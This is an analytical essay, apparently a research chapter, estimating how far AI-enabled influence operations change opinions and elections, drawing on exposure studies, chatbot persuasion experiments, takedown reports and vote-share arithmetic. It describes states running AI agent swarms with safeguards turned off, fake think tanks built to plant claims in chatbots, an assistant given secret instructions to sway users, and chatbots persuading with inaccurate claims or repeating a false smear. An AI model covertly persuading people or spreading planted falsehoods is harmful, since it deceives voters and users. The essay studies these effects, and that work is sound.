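OpenAI also has a stake in these ratings, because a low rating suggests that ChatGPT has done little harm and a dramatic case makes its investigators look useful. The June 2026 report needs particular care, because OpenAI depends on data centres and a link to Beijing could discredit Americans who object to them. OpenAI did call the debate over data centres legitimate, and its finding that the Chinese campaign had not visibly shifted opinion goes against that interest. Outsiders can check some ratings, because Nimmo based the scale on public evidence, but they need the names of the accounts and outlets. For Bogus Bylines, journalists supplied some of those names.

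A rating also describes an operation only up to the day a company publishes the rating. An investigator who found *Patriot*'s letter about AIDS in 1984, a year before Moscow revived the story, would have rated it Category 4 at most and moved on.

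## Exposure studies and persuasion experiments

Two groups of researchers have questioned people who saw an influence operation's posts, which the companies that publish takedown reports have not done. They studied the Twitter accounts of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company that Yevgeny Prigozhin paid to pose as ordinary Americans online. Using data from 2016 to 2018, before propagandists had generative AI, they found no detectable change in people's politics. More recent experiments with AI-written articles and chatbots have found effects that are large by the standards of political campaigns. Much of the difference comes from how people encounter the message.

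### Russian accounts on Twitter

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 Americans who let researchers link their Twitter accounts to a survey. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in April 2016 and just before the November election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and identified those that Twitter later traced to foreign operations.

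About 63 per cent of the sample had at least one Russian post in their feed, which would mean some 32 million Americans. But 1 per cent of the sample, about 15 people, received 70 per cent of all the Russian posts, and a tenth received 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the typical feed contained no Russian posts. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so most of the material went to people who probably supported Trump already. These figures count posts that people could have seen, since the researchers couldn't tell which ones anyone had read.

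The survey asked people for their general ideology and their views on eight issues, such as the wall on the Mexican border. It also asked where they thought the two candidates stood, to measure how polarised politics looked to them. This gave 18 outcomes, and Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between any of them and Russian posts. For 17 of the 18, they could rule out a link larger than 0.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, 0.2 standard deviations is six points. A field experiment on targeted issue advertisements found an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations, so the study could have missed an effect much larger than an advertisement's, although its estimates were mostly around 0.05.

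The limit on votes is tighter. The best estimate is that the Russian posts lowered Trump's vote share among these Twitter users by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so a gain of 0.78 points among them would be roughly 0.16 points among all voters and would change the gap between the candidates by up to a third of a point. That could have decided Michigan, which Trump won by 0.23 points, but not Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, which Clinton also needed and which he won by more than 0.7 points.

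The researchers could not assign the posts at random, so this calculation assumes that people who saw more Russian posts would otherwise have changed their votes in the same way as people who saw fewer. The results for heavy exposure also depend on very few people. The study does not cover Facebook or the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

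*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) examined actual contact with the agency's accounts, such as liking a post, following an account or having a friend who mentioned one. The researchers had surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October and November 2017 for another purpose. About 19 per cent of them had interacted with the accounts at some point, but only 44 did so for the first time between the two surveys. On six measures, including feelings about the other party, political views and the political accounts that people followed, these 44 did not change detectably more than the 1,106 people who had no contact.

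With only 44 people in one group, a simple comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is 0.43 standard deviations or larger. In a later experiment, a whole conversation with a persuasive chatbot had an effect of 0.36, so this study could easily have missed an effect of that size. Bail and colleagues also ran a longer test, from February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people who had contact and 1,017 who had none. The larger contact group lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 0.21, but the only measure available was a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, on which people seldom change their answer.

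The study provides better evidence on who came into contact with the Russian accounts. Contact was most common among people who mainly followed accounts on their own political side, and it made up an average of 0.1 per cent of their activity on Twitter. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that did find changes in how often contacted users tweeted and in the tone of their tweets, though the working paper describes the result as correlational.

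Neither study tests what AI could do. The agency's staff wrote their posts by hand, often in clumsy English. Posts written by a good language model might have persuaded more of their readers, but the model alone would not have put them in front of undecided voters.

### Propaganda articles written by AI

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiment to compare AI-written propaganda with propaganda from real covert campaigns. In December 2021, the researchers took six short articles from Iranian and Russian campaigns and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three new articles on each topic. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the main claim of each article. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

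| What people had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better instructions | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from better instructions | 52.7% |

The researchers chose the best articles by their results in this same experiment, so some probably scored well by chance, and the last figure is likely too high. In the other rows, even GPT-3, which is now very old, nearly matched human propagandists with little help.

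The original propaganda also had large effects. Of every 100 readers, 76 would not otherwise have agreed, and the propaganda persuaded 23 of them. That is a persuasion rate of about 30 per cent, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for Serbian radio in Croatia. But these readers only had to tick a box straight after reading an article, whereas Croatian villagers had to change their vote. Most of the readers had probably never thought about Saudi money for the wall and had nothing to weigh the article against.

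A Russian operation soon adopted the same model for DCWeekly, a fake American news site with invented journalists. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected the 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators mostly copied stories from other outlets, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day, they had GPT-3 rewrite stories, and they sometimes forgot to delete its notes, including one about an article's cynical tone toward NATO and American politicians.

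After the change, the site published 2.4 times as much per day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues left out the two slow months just before the change because including them would have exaggerated the increase. The site also covered a wider range of topics. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as the number of staff, but AI could add the slant they wanted, which let them use sources that lacked it.

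The researchers also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten written before the change and ten written after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

AI mainly gave DCWeekly better cover. Thousands of routine articles made the site look like a real newspaper, just as accurate news and dance music had made Delmer's stations sound German. The site's purpose was to launder over a dozen carefully made false stories, the best known of which was that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated that story on social media. The survey does not show how many people read the routine articles.

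### Conversations with chatbots

A chatbot can answer a reader's own objections, whereas a newspaper article makes the same argument to everyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbot persuasion with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about nine minutes and seven exchanges. On average, the chatbots moved opinion 9.4 points more than in a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. These points measure the level of agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

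The experiments also compared different ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Training small and large open models to pick the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
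| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The small gain from personal information is surprising, because many people's fears about AI propaganda centre on messages tailored to each voter. The result for open models matters more for influence operations. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose what the chatbot said. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. A state with modest resources could do the same, and no AI company would see the conversations.

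The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Raters judged 81 per cent of all claims accurate, but nearly 30 per cent were inaccurate when chatbots used the most persuasive combination of methods. That combination moved people by about 16 points, and by 26 points if they had started out disagreeing. The errors seem to have been a side effect, because telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. A propagandist would therefore gain more from making many plausible points than from telling an outright lie.

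Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues studied candidates rather than issues, testing chatbots on 2,306 people before the 2024 American election (Waldron 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Rand told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect", though the 3.9 points were about four times the effect of a typical campaign advertisement. The same method moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118) in 2025. Americans may have been harder to move because most had been arguing about Trump for nine years by 2024.

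When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift remained. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the figure for the American election study at about a third.

### Experts, canvassers and petitions

The chatbots in these studies are now out of date, and newer ones are stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders, the best of whom could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The humans included crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

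| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters trained by practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have said at each point in their own conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

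The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters. Normally it wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. On social media, a 300-word comment looks strange and few people read it. A fake account on X that writes short replies may persuade no better than a skilled human, though one operator could run thousands of such accounts.

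Opinions are also easier to move than behaviour, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. People also gave slightly more money to the organisations behind the petitions.

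The chatbots that changed opinions most were no better at getting signatures. Packing a conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight methods for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from existing supporters. This fits the wartime record, in which propaganda worked best on audiences that already wanted to take the action it promoted, such as the Italian partisans. An operation could therefore get people to act without changing anyone's opinion, by finding supporters and giving them something easy to do.

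Signing a petition is a much smaller step than surrendering or changing a vote. It takes a minute and carries little risk, and participants in this study could sign right after the conversation.

### A chatbot in everyday use

Participants in all these experiments talked about politics because researchers paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with most of the features of ChatGPT or Claude and got 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could bring up the subject only once per conversation, and only where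 it fit naturally, for example in a chat about jobs or taxes. A second group had a normal assistant. A third had a normal assistant followed by one openly persuasive conversation of the kind usually used in experiments.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the single open conversation. If the question had been a ballot measure, the conversation would have moved 21 per cent of voters and the hidden persuasion about 1 per cent, an estimate so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

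Velez and colleagues also give enough detail to work out roughly where the effect was lost.

| Comparison | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |
| Hidden persuasion, on people it reached who had a chance to discuss the topic in the last day | 0.14 |
| Hidden persuasion, on everyone it reached | 0.068 |
| Hidden persuasion, on everyone with the secret instructions | 0.034 |

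The effect first fell by a factor of about 2.6, mostly because the message was weaker. The assistant spent about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. The effect then roughly halved, probably because it faded over time, and roughly halved again because some people never saw the argument. In total, it fell about tenfold. This is only a rough account. The people in the second row differ from the rest because of how they used the assistant, and the paper warns against reading that figure as cause and effect.

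Basic income should have been an easy topic for persuasion, because few Americans hold strong views on it and conversations about work and money give plenty of openings. Even so, the assistant raised it in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, so the team added an economics news story and suggested topics to prompt conversations about money. More exposure did not seem to increase the effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views moved no further.

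The users rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the normal one, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The instructions were also mild, and a company willing to lose users could push harder. It could train a model for persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, instead of only giving it instructions. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. Velez and colleagues also imitated a company that controls an assistant people use every day. Few foreign states are in that position, and an operator with fake accounts gets less of people's time and trust.

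### Why the effects shrink outside experiments

In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American political campaigns. In a typical experiment, a campaign visited, phoned or wrote to randomly chosen voters, and researchers compared them with voters the campaign had left alone. In general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Bail and colleagues cite the result as exactly zero, while Vargiu and Nai cite it for the claim that political advertising shifts votes by less than a percentage point. The two citations are compatible because the estimate has a margin of error. Kalla and Broockman did find effects when campaigns contacted voters long before an election and researchers measured the result immediately, but those effects faded.

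That is the closest comparison for a foreign operation aimed at an election, and in most ways it is likely to overstate the operation's effect. An American campaign has voter lists and local volunteers, and it doesn't have to hide its identity. But a foreign operator might gain something from tactics a campaign would avoid, such as forged documents, which none of these experiments tested.

The first reason for the gap is that participants in experiments are paid to read the article or finish the chat. Outside experiments, people have to choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about immigration, and Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their findings. Elections and voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. An operation that relies on long conversations therefore needs a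 way to start them, and chatbots are not obviously better at that than leaflets were.

Competing messages also matter. In the American election experiment, each participant spoke to one chatbot arguing for one candidate, with no reply from the other side. Outside an experiment, a voter sees both campaigns, the news and friends who disagree. The Twitter users in 2016 had about 35 posts from news media and politicians for every Russian one. Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out, which may be part of the reason the field experiments found no effect. A voter who has already heard the case for both candidates many times has little left to learn from one more visit. If both sides in an election use equally good chatbots, their effects could also cancel out, even if each chatbot works very well on its own.

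Most experiments also measure opinion within minutes. If an average chatbot moves someone 9.4 points and about 40 per cent of that remains after a month, the lasting shift is just under four points. That is still large by the standards of advertising, so fading explains only part of the gap. Fading matters least for operations aimed at an event soon after the message. A false story released two days before a vote leaves little time for its effect to fade or for opponents to answer it.

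The last reason is that people in experiments are unusual. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants in paid surveys agree in advance to hear arguments, and experimenters can assign a Trump supporter to a chatbot that argues for Harris. Outside experiments, Trump supporters mostly see material that agrees with them, as the Russian posts of 2016 did, and people who bring up politics with a chatbot probably have fixed views already.

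Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, much as German prisoners may have praised Allied leaflets. Someone who answers the same question before and after a one-sided chat can easily guess the purpose. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the election experiments, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. The real petition signatures and the part of the shift that remained a month later suggest that politeness is not the main explanation, but it could make the immediate effects look larger than they are.

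All four reasons weaken when an operation finds an audience that has few settled views, hears little from the other side and is looking for information. Audiences for obscure foreign policy claims, like those in the GPT-3 experiment, come close to meeting these conditions. So do voters considering ballot measures. In the American study, a chatbot moved opinion in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs by more than ten points. The gap would also narrow if voters began asking chatbots whom to vote for. In that same week of September 2026, about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude was a request for a voting recommendation.

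## An estimate for AI-enabled operations

Nobody has yet shown that an AI-enabled operation changed an election, so any estimate of how often one will do so has to rest on indirect evidence. One can multiply the probabilities of each step between a post and a vote, or count the operations that companies have exposed and see how many had any success. Both methods are crude, but they show which assumptions the estimate depends on.

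### From a post to a changed result

For an operation that backs one candidate, the gain in that candidate's share of the vote is roughly:

exposure × effect size × persistence

Exposure is the share of voters who see enough of the material for it to matter, and persistence is the fraction of the effect that remains on polling day. Suppose an operation reaches 5 per cent of voters and makes them 3 percentage points more likely to vote for its candidate, and a third of that effect lasts until polling day. The candidate gains 0.05 × 3 × 1/3 = 0.05 points, or five votes in every 10,000. If all those votes come from the main rival, the gap between the two changes by 0.1 points.

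These inputs are illustrative, and the first two are probably generous. One-third is about the share of the effect that remained a month after the chatbot conversations in the American election study. Three points is a little less than the chatbot moved likely Trump voters, but that shift was measured on a 100-point scale of support, and real campaign contact in general elections had an average effect of about zero.

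A recent case illustrates how large an audience 5 per cent exposure would require. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account. Even if every viewer had been a different Texan voter, the video would have reached less than 5 per cent of the state's more than 18 million registered voters, and many viewers must have lived elsewhere.

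The operation can change the winner only in elections closer than the shift it causes. If a fifth of elections have a gap of under six points, as in the earlier illustration for great-power interventions, and the gaps are evenly spread, then about one election in 30 falls within each one-point band, and about one in 300 has a gap under 0.1 points. In half of those, the candidate the operation favours would already be ahead, so the operation would change the winner in about one election in 600.

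| What changes | Exposed | Effect (points) | Share lasting | Gain in vote share (points) | Change in gap (points) | Winner changes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First illustration | 5% | 3 | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 in 600 |
| Ten times the exposure | 50% | 3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 in 60 |
| A weaker effect | 5% | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 1 in 3,600 |
| A stronger effect | 5% | 10 | 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 in 180 |
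| No fading | 5% | 3 | All | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1 in 200 |

With all three inputs at their highest, the candidate would gain five points. That is well above the three points Levin found for great powers, which could also use money and threats. The inputs probably can't all be high together, because material that reaches half an electorate is usually short and general, while the ten-point effects came from long conversations with people who had agreed to have them.

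Whether an operation changes an election's result depends as much on how close the election is as on anything the operator does. American presidential elections are closer than the table assumes, since 11 of the 20 from 1948 to 2024 had a popular-vote gap under six points. The Electoral College can make them closer still. Shifting the gap by one point toward the loser in every state would have reversed the elections of 2000, 2016 and 2020. A shift of 0.1 points would have reversed only 2000, when 537 votes decided Florida. The confusing layout of one county's ballot may also have been enough to decide that election, so an operation that changed the result would have been only one of many deciding factors.

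Exposure is the input with the widest plausible range, and operators can buy it. In a three-year investigation of a covert advertising campaign with a colleague, Jones (2026) counted 533 million recorded exposures to its anti-Muslim, anti-migrant and anti-Qatar advertisements in 30 countries. Meta removed the first network in May 2024, but the advertisements came back under new names that November. If the average person saw the advertisements ten times, the campaign reached 53 million people over 37 months, and nobody knows how many of them changed their minds.

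Who sees the material also matters. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts in 2016 as Democrats or independents did. If three-quarters of an operation's audience already back its candidate, only the remaining quarter can switch, so the gain in the first illustration falls from 0.05 points to about 0.01.

### None in thirty

The second approach is based only on results, not on how persuasion works. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations. Bot Mutiny reports that Dark Clark was the first to reach Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, and NPR describes it as the widest-reaching that the company has found. So none of the 30 reached Category 6, which covers operations that prompt a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence.

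If each operation has a probability *p* of reaching Category 6, the chance that 30 in a row fail to do so is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If the true rate were above 9.5 per cent, a run of 30 without a single case would happen less than one time in 20. The common shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials gives 10 per cent.

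The true rate could be far below this upper limit. If one in 600 operations succeeded, a sample of 30 would almost always contain no successes. Lowering the upper limit to one in 600 would take about 1,800 operations without a success, so these data can't confirm or refute the first estimate.

The limit also depends on how the operations are rated. Counting the school events in Peru as concrete action would give one case in 30 and raise the upper limit to about 15 per cent. Ratings can also fall. OpenAI first put the Russian operation Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category 2 after the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their own content to the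 sites.

The 30 operations are also not 30 independent trials, because some operators appear more than once. If they amounted to 15 independent trials, the limit would be 18 per cent.

The more serious problem is that OpenAI's cases are not a random sample. The company finds operators who use its products and make mistakes, and it often stops them early. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) describes operations that this sample would probably miss. Iran, China and groups in Israel built agents on Chinese open-source models, usually with the safeguards turned off. Hundreds of these agents opened their own accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false content. The campaigns were crude, so the missing operations are not necessarily the successful ones, but the 9.5 per cent limit can't be applied to them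 or to operations that nobody has found.

Most of the 30 operations also used models weaker than today's. Category 6 does not measure outcomes directly, and an operation could flip a close election without anyone noticing.

### The case for using the old record

Past campaigns are a good guide to AI-enabled ones if AI mainly lets propagandists produce more material, because volume seldom limited them. The Allies dropped 982 million leaflets from Bari alone with little sign of an effect, and the Social Design Agency claimed 34 million comments in four months. In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because people already have far more false material available than they ever look at, and those who read a lot of it mostly went looking for it.

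Wilde's *From Panic to Policy* adds that success depends on existing conditions in a country, such as doubt about its institutions and leaders, which a foreign state cannot easily create. It cites Mercier's view that people ignore most attempts to sway them, and that failing to accept true things is a bigger problem than believing false ones. The American armed forces spent hundreds of millions of dollars on propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere, with mixed results. Wilde also argues that if researchers cannot work out how media change people, foreign propagandists probably can't either. This argument is weaker than the others because an operator can test messages by trial and error without knowing why one works.

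Jacob Shapiro, who worked on the review of 82 studies, made a similar case in a 2025 talk. According to *Disinformation* (2025), a summary published by the British security research centre CREST, he said that direct exposure to influence operations in the United States was tiny, so any effect there must come through some other route. Research on persuasion suggested small, short-term effects on less prominent issues. He also said that most states had given up online operations abroad, and that by 2023 only China and Russia were starting new ones. Iran's recent campaigns are evidence against that last claim, although Shapiro could reply that Iran's social media comments got almost no response.

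A rough calculation supports the idea that labour was not the main constraint. If a full conversation makes a voter ten points more likely to support a candidate, and a third of that effect lasts, an operator would need to talk to 1.5 per cent of voters to match the 0.05 points in the first illustration. In a country with 50 million voters, that means 750,000 conversations of about nine minutes each, or 112,500 hours, which 56 people could do in a year of full-time work. The Internet Research Agency had hundreds of staff, so Russia could have paid for this in 2016. Finding 750,000 persuadable strangers willing to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with an unknown account would have been much harder.

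The 2026 takedowns also fit this view. OpenAI wrote that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier.

### The case against

The opposing argument starts from the fact that no past operator had a machine that could talk to each target separately, in any language and at almost no cost. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by Josh Goldstein, Renée DiResta and other researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown, predicted that cheaper text would draw in more actors, including propagandists for hire. Personal messages and live one-to-one chats would become affordable, and operators who did not know a country's language or culture could write as if they did. Varied text would also make their accounts harder to detect.

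Iranian writers placed articles that editors accepted, and DiResta reported that Iranian state propagandists had used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. In a conversation for Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, she said that fake accounts could now go back and forth with people, making covert social media work much more capable. Documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, discussed in Lawfare, describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates durable false personas. The documents show what the company offered, and companies that sell propaganda have reason to overstate what it can do. The psychological profiles may be the least useful part, since personal information added only 0.4 points to persuasion in the British experiments.

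Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, accepts that personalisation adds little but still expects a large change. He attributes persuasion to a large volume of plausible claims, which anyone can produce with an open model on a laptop. He imagines a local candidate whose bot talks to voters about housing, detects that one of them cares more about schools and reframes its argument. The same false identity could keep talking to people on several platforms from one election to the next. He concludes that AI may decide close contests, but he expects every campaign to use such tools, which would cancel out much of their effect. A foreign state would gain most where its opponents were slower to adopt them, or where the local campaigns ignored the issue it cared about.

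Groups of agents might also solve the problem of finding an audience. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes AI swarms as lasting groups of coordinated agents that adapt to feedback from a platform and make an organised campaign look like ordinary social life. Schroeder and his colleagues built a simulated platform and ran campaigns on it with up to 100,000 agents. The campaigns shifted the beliefs of the simulated people, which makes the simulation useful for practising detection. But the size of the shift depends on how persuadable the researchers made those people, so it cannot be used as an effect size for real ones.

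Defenders of the historical record can answer most of this by pointing to limited exposure. Their best evidence is the eight-week test of a hidden persuader, in which few conversations gave the assistant a chance to persuade and it barely changed opinions.

One counterargument is that a swarm doesn't need to wait for an opening. The Burke Institute's operators were already using ChatGPT to write replies to real users on Substack, and an agent could look all day for people who have just said they are undecided. It would also be better at the conversation than most human staff, at least where it could write long replies. OpenAI also considered the Burke Institute significant less for its audience than for the infrastructure it had built, which its operators could expand later.

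Much of this disagreement depends on the share of undecided voters who will hold a real political conversation with an account they do not know, which nobody has measured. The historical record should be a good guide to AI-enabled operations if that share is one in a thousand, but not if it is one in ten, because leaflets and radio could not reply to people.

### When chatbots repeat the story

Chatbots could weaken the exposure limit in a different way, since people ask them questions and tend to treat the replies as information. Almost 24 hours after the Talarico video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when NewsGuard asked whether he had faced such an accusation. Google's AI Overview also repeated it, citing sources that did not mention the matter. Brandt blames a data void, a period when a false claim is online without reliable reporting on it.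 It is unclear whether Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the video, meant to influence chatbots or just benefited from them.

*Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created. It published over 100 reports in little more than a week, none with a named author, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

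Shapiro, by contrast, found that language models did not consistently repeat Russian propaganda, even when asked questions drawn from it, and that GPT tended to hedge when there was little evidence on a subject. In the Talarico case there was hardly any reliable evidence, but the chatbots did not hedge. Both findings can be true because an audit across many topics measures average behavior, while the Talarico case involved a claim on its first day. Planted claims probably have little effect on chatbots' answers about well-known subjects and more effect on their answers about breaking news and obscure subjects. Few voters are likely to ask about a particular false story before a correction appears, but propaganda works best when people are looking for an answer, as these few voters would be.

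### Rare large effects

The average in the table could come from very different patterns. Every operation might give its candidate 0.05 points, or one operation in 100 might give its candidate five points while the rest do nothing. If the gaps between candidates are spread evenly from zero to ten points, both patterns change the same share of elections, one in 600.

The two worlds would look quite different to a researcher, though. In the second, about three in four samples of 30 operations would contain no large success. Studies of typical operations would find effects near zero and miss the cases that mattered. Takedown reports and experiments are therefore much better evidence about ordinary operations than about exceptional ones.

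Large effects are most likely where the outcome depends on a few people's decisions. In Guatemala in 1954, it depended on what a group of army officers believed about an American invasion. A forged order needs to fool only its recipients, and only for a few hours. Early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a poor-quality fake video showed President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender, and they kept fighting. A convincing one, sent to a unit that had lost contact with its headquarters, would be more dangerous. AI has improved such forgeries far more than it has improved access to undecided voters, but they have few close historical parallels. The nearest is probably Aspidistra's false evacuation orders in 1945, which led the German authorities to stop using ordinary radio.

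A small shift in votes can also have a large effect near a threshold. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, the prime minister missed the run-off by fewer than 3,000 votes, about 0.03 percentage points. An operation as weak as the one in the first illustration could have changed who faced Georgescu, though it could not have put Georgescu himself in the run-off. Nobody could have planned this, because the polls did not show how close the race for second place would be.

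AI could raise the number of changed elections by making more operations possible, even if no single operation became more persuasive. If each operation has a one in 600 chance of changing an election result, 100 operations have a 15 per cent chance of changing at least one, and 1,000 have a chance of about 81 per cent. This calculation assumes the operations are independent, which many would not be. A hundred campaigns aimed at the same election would compete for the same readers, and some would back opposite sides.

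### Effects without persuasion

A vote-share estimate also leaves out operations that aim to do something other than change beliefs. Linvill and Patrick Warren, who run a media research centre at Clemson University, studied 11 false stories that Storm-1516 spread about Zelensky's supposed luxury purchases. They discussed the results in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). For words that people had rarely connected with Zelensky before, such as "yacht" and "Cartier", they measured the share of X posts mentioning him that also contained the word. In the week after a story appeared, an average of 8 per cent of the posts about Zelensky were about it.

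Linvill argues that changing what people talk about can matter as much as changing what they think, because politicians may take the conversation for public opinion. The before-and-after comparison is convincing evidence that the operation caused the talk. It doesn't measure how many people posting believed the story, since posts mocking it also contain the word "yacht". The researchers also chose stories that were already well documented, and these may have spread further than most.

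A state's reaction can have a larger effect than the original material. The Romanian court could annul an election even if none of Georgescu's opponents believed the TikTok videos. In Bolivia, a fake recording led the government to deny a plan it did not have. Johnson treats such denials as a sign that a story has become too big to ignore. A government that answers every small forgery will give operators publicity. But silence also does harm when the false story is about something urgent, like the water supply.

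The same reactions can damage trust in elections. If officials keep announcing foreign plots, voters may come to doubt results that nobody tampered with. This effect is harder to measure than an effect on votes, because trust also falls when people's own side loses.

AI may add most to harassment, because harassment works without convincing anyone. MLex (2026) summarised an OpenAI report on Chinese operations to silence critics at home and abroad, which included thousands of fake accounts that reported dissidents' accounts to the platforms. Nimmo called these efforts "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). If a platform acts on false complaints, it removes a real person's account, and the operator can see at once whether the attempt worked. AI agents could file such complaints with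 far fewer staff. The target is one person or a small group, so the operator needs no mass audience, and the limits that held back leaflets and radio hardly apply.
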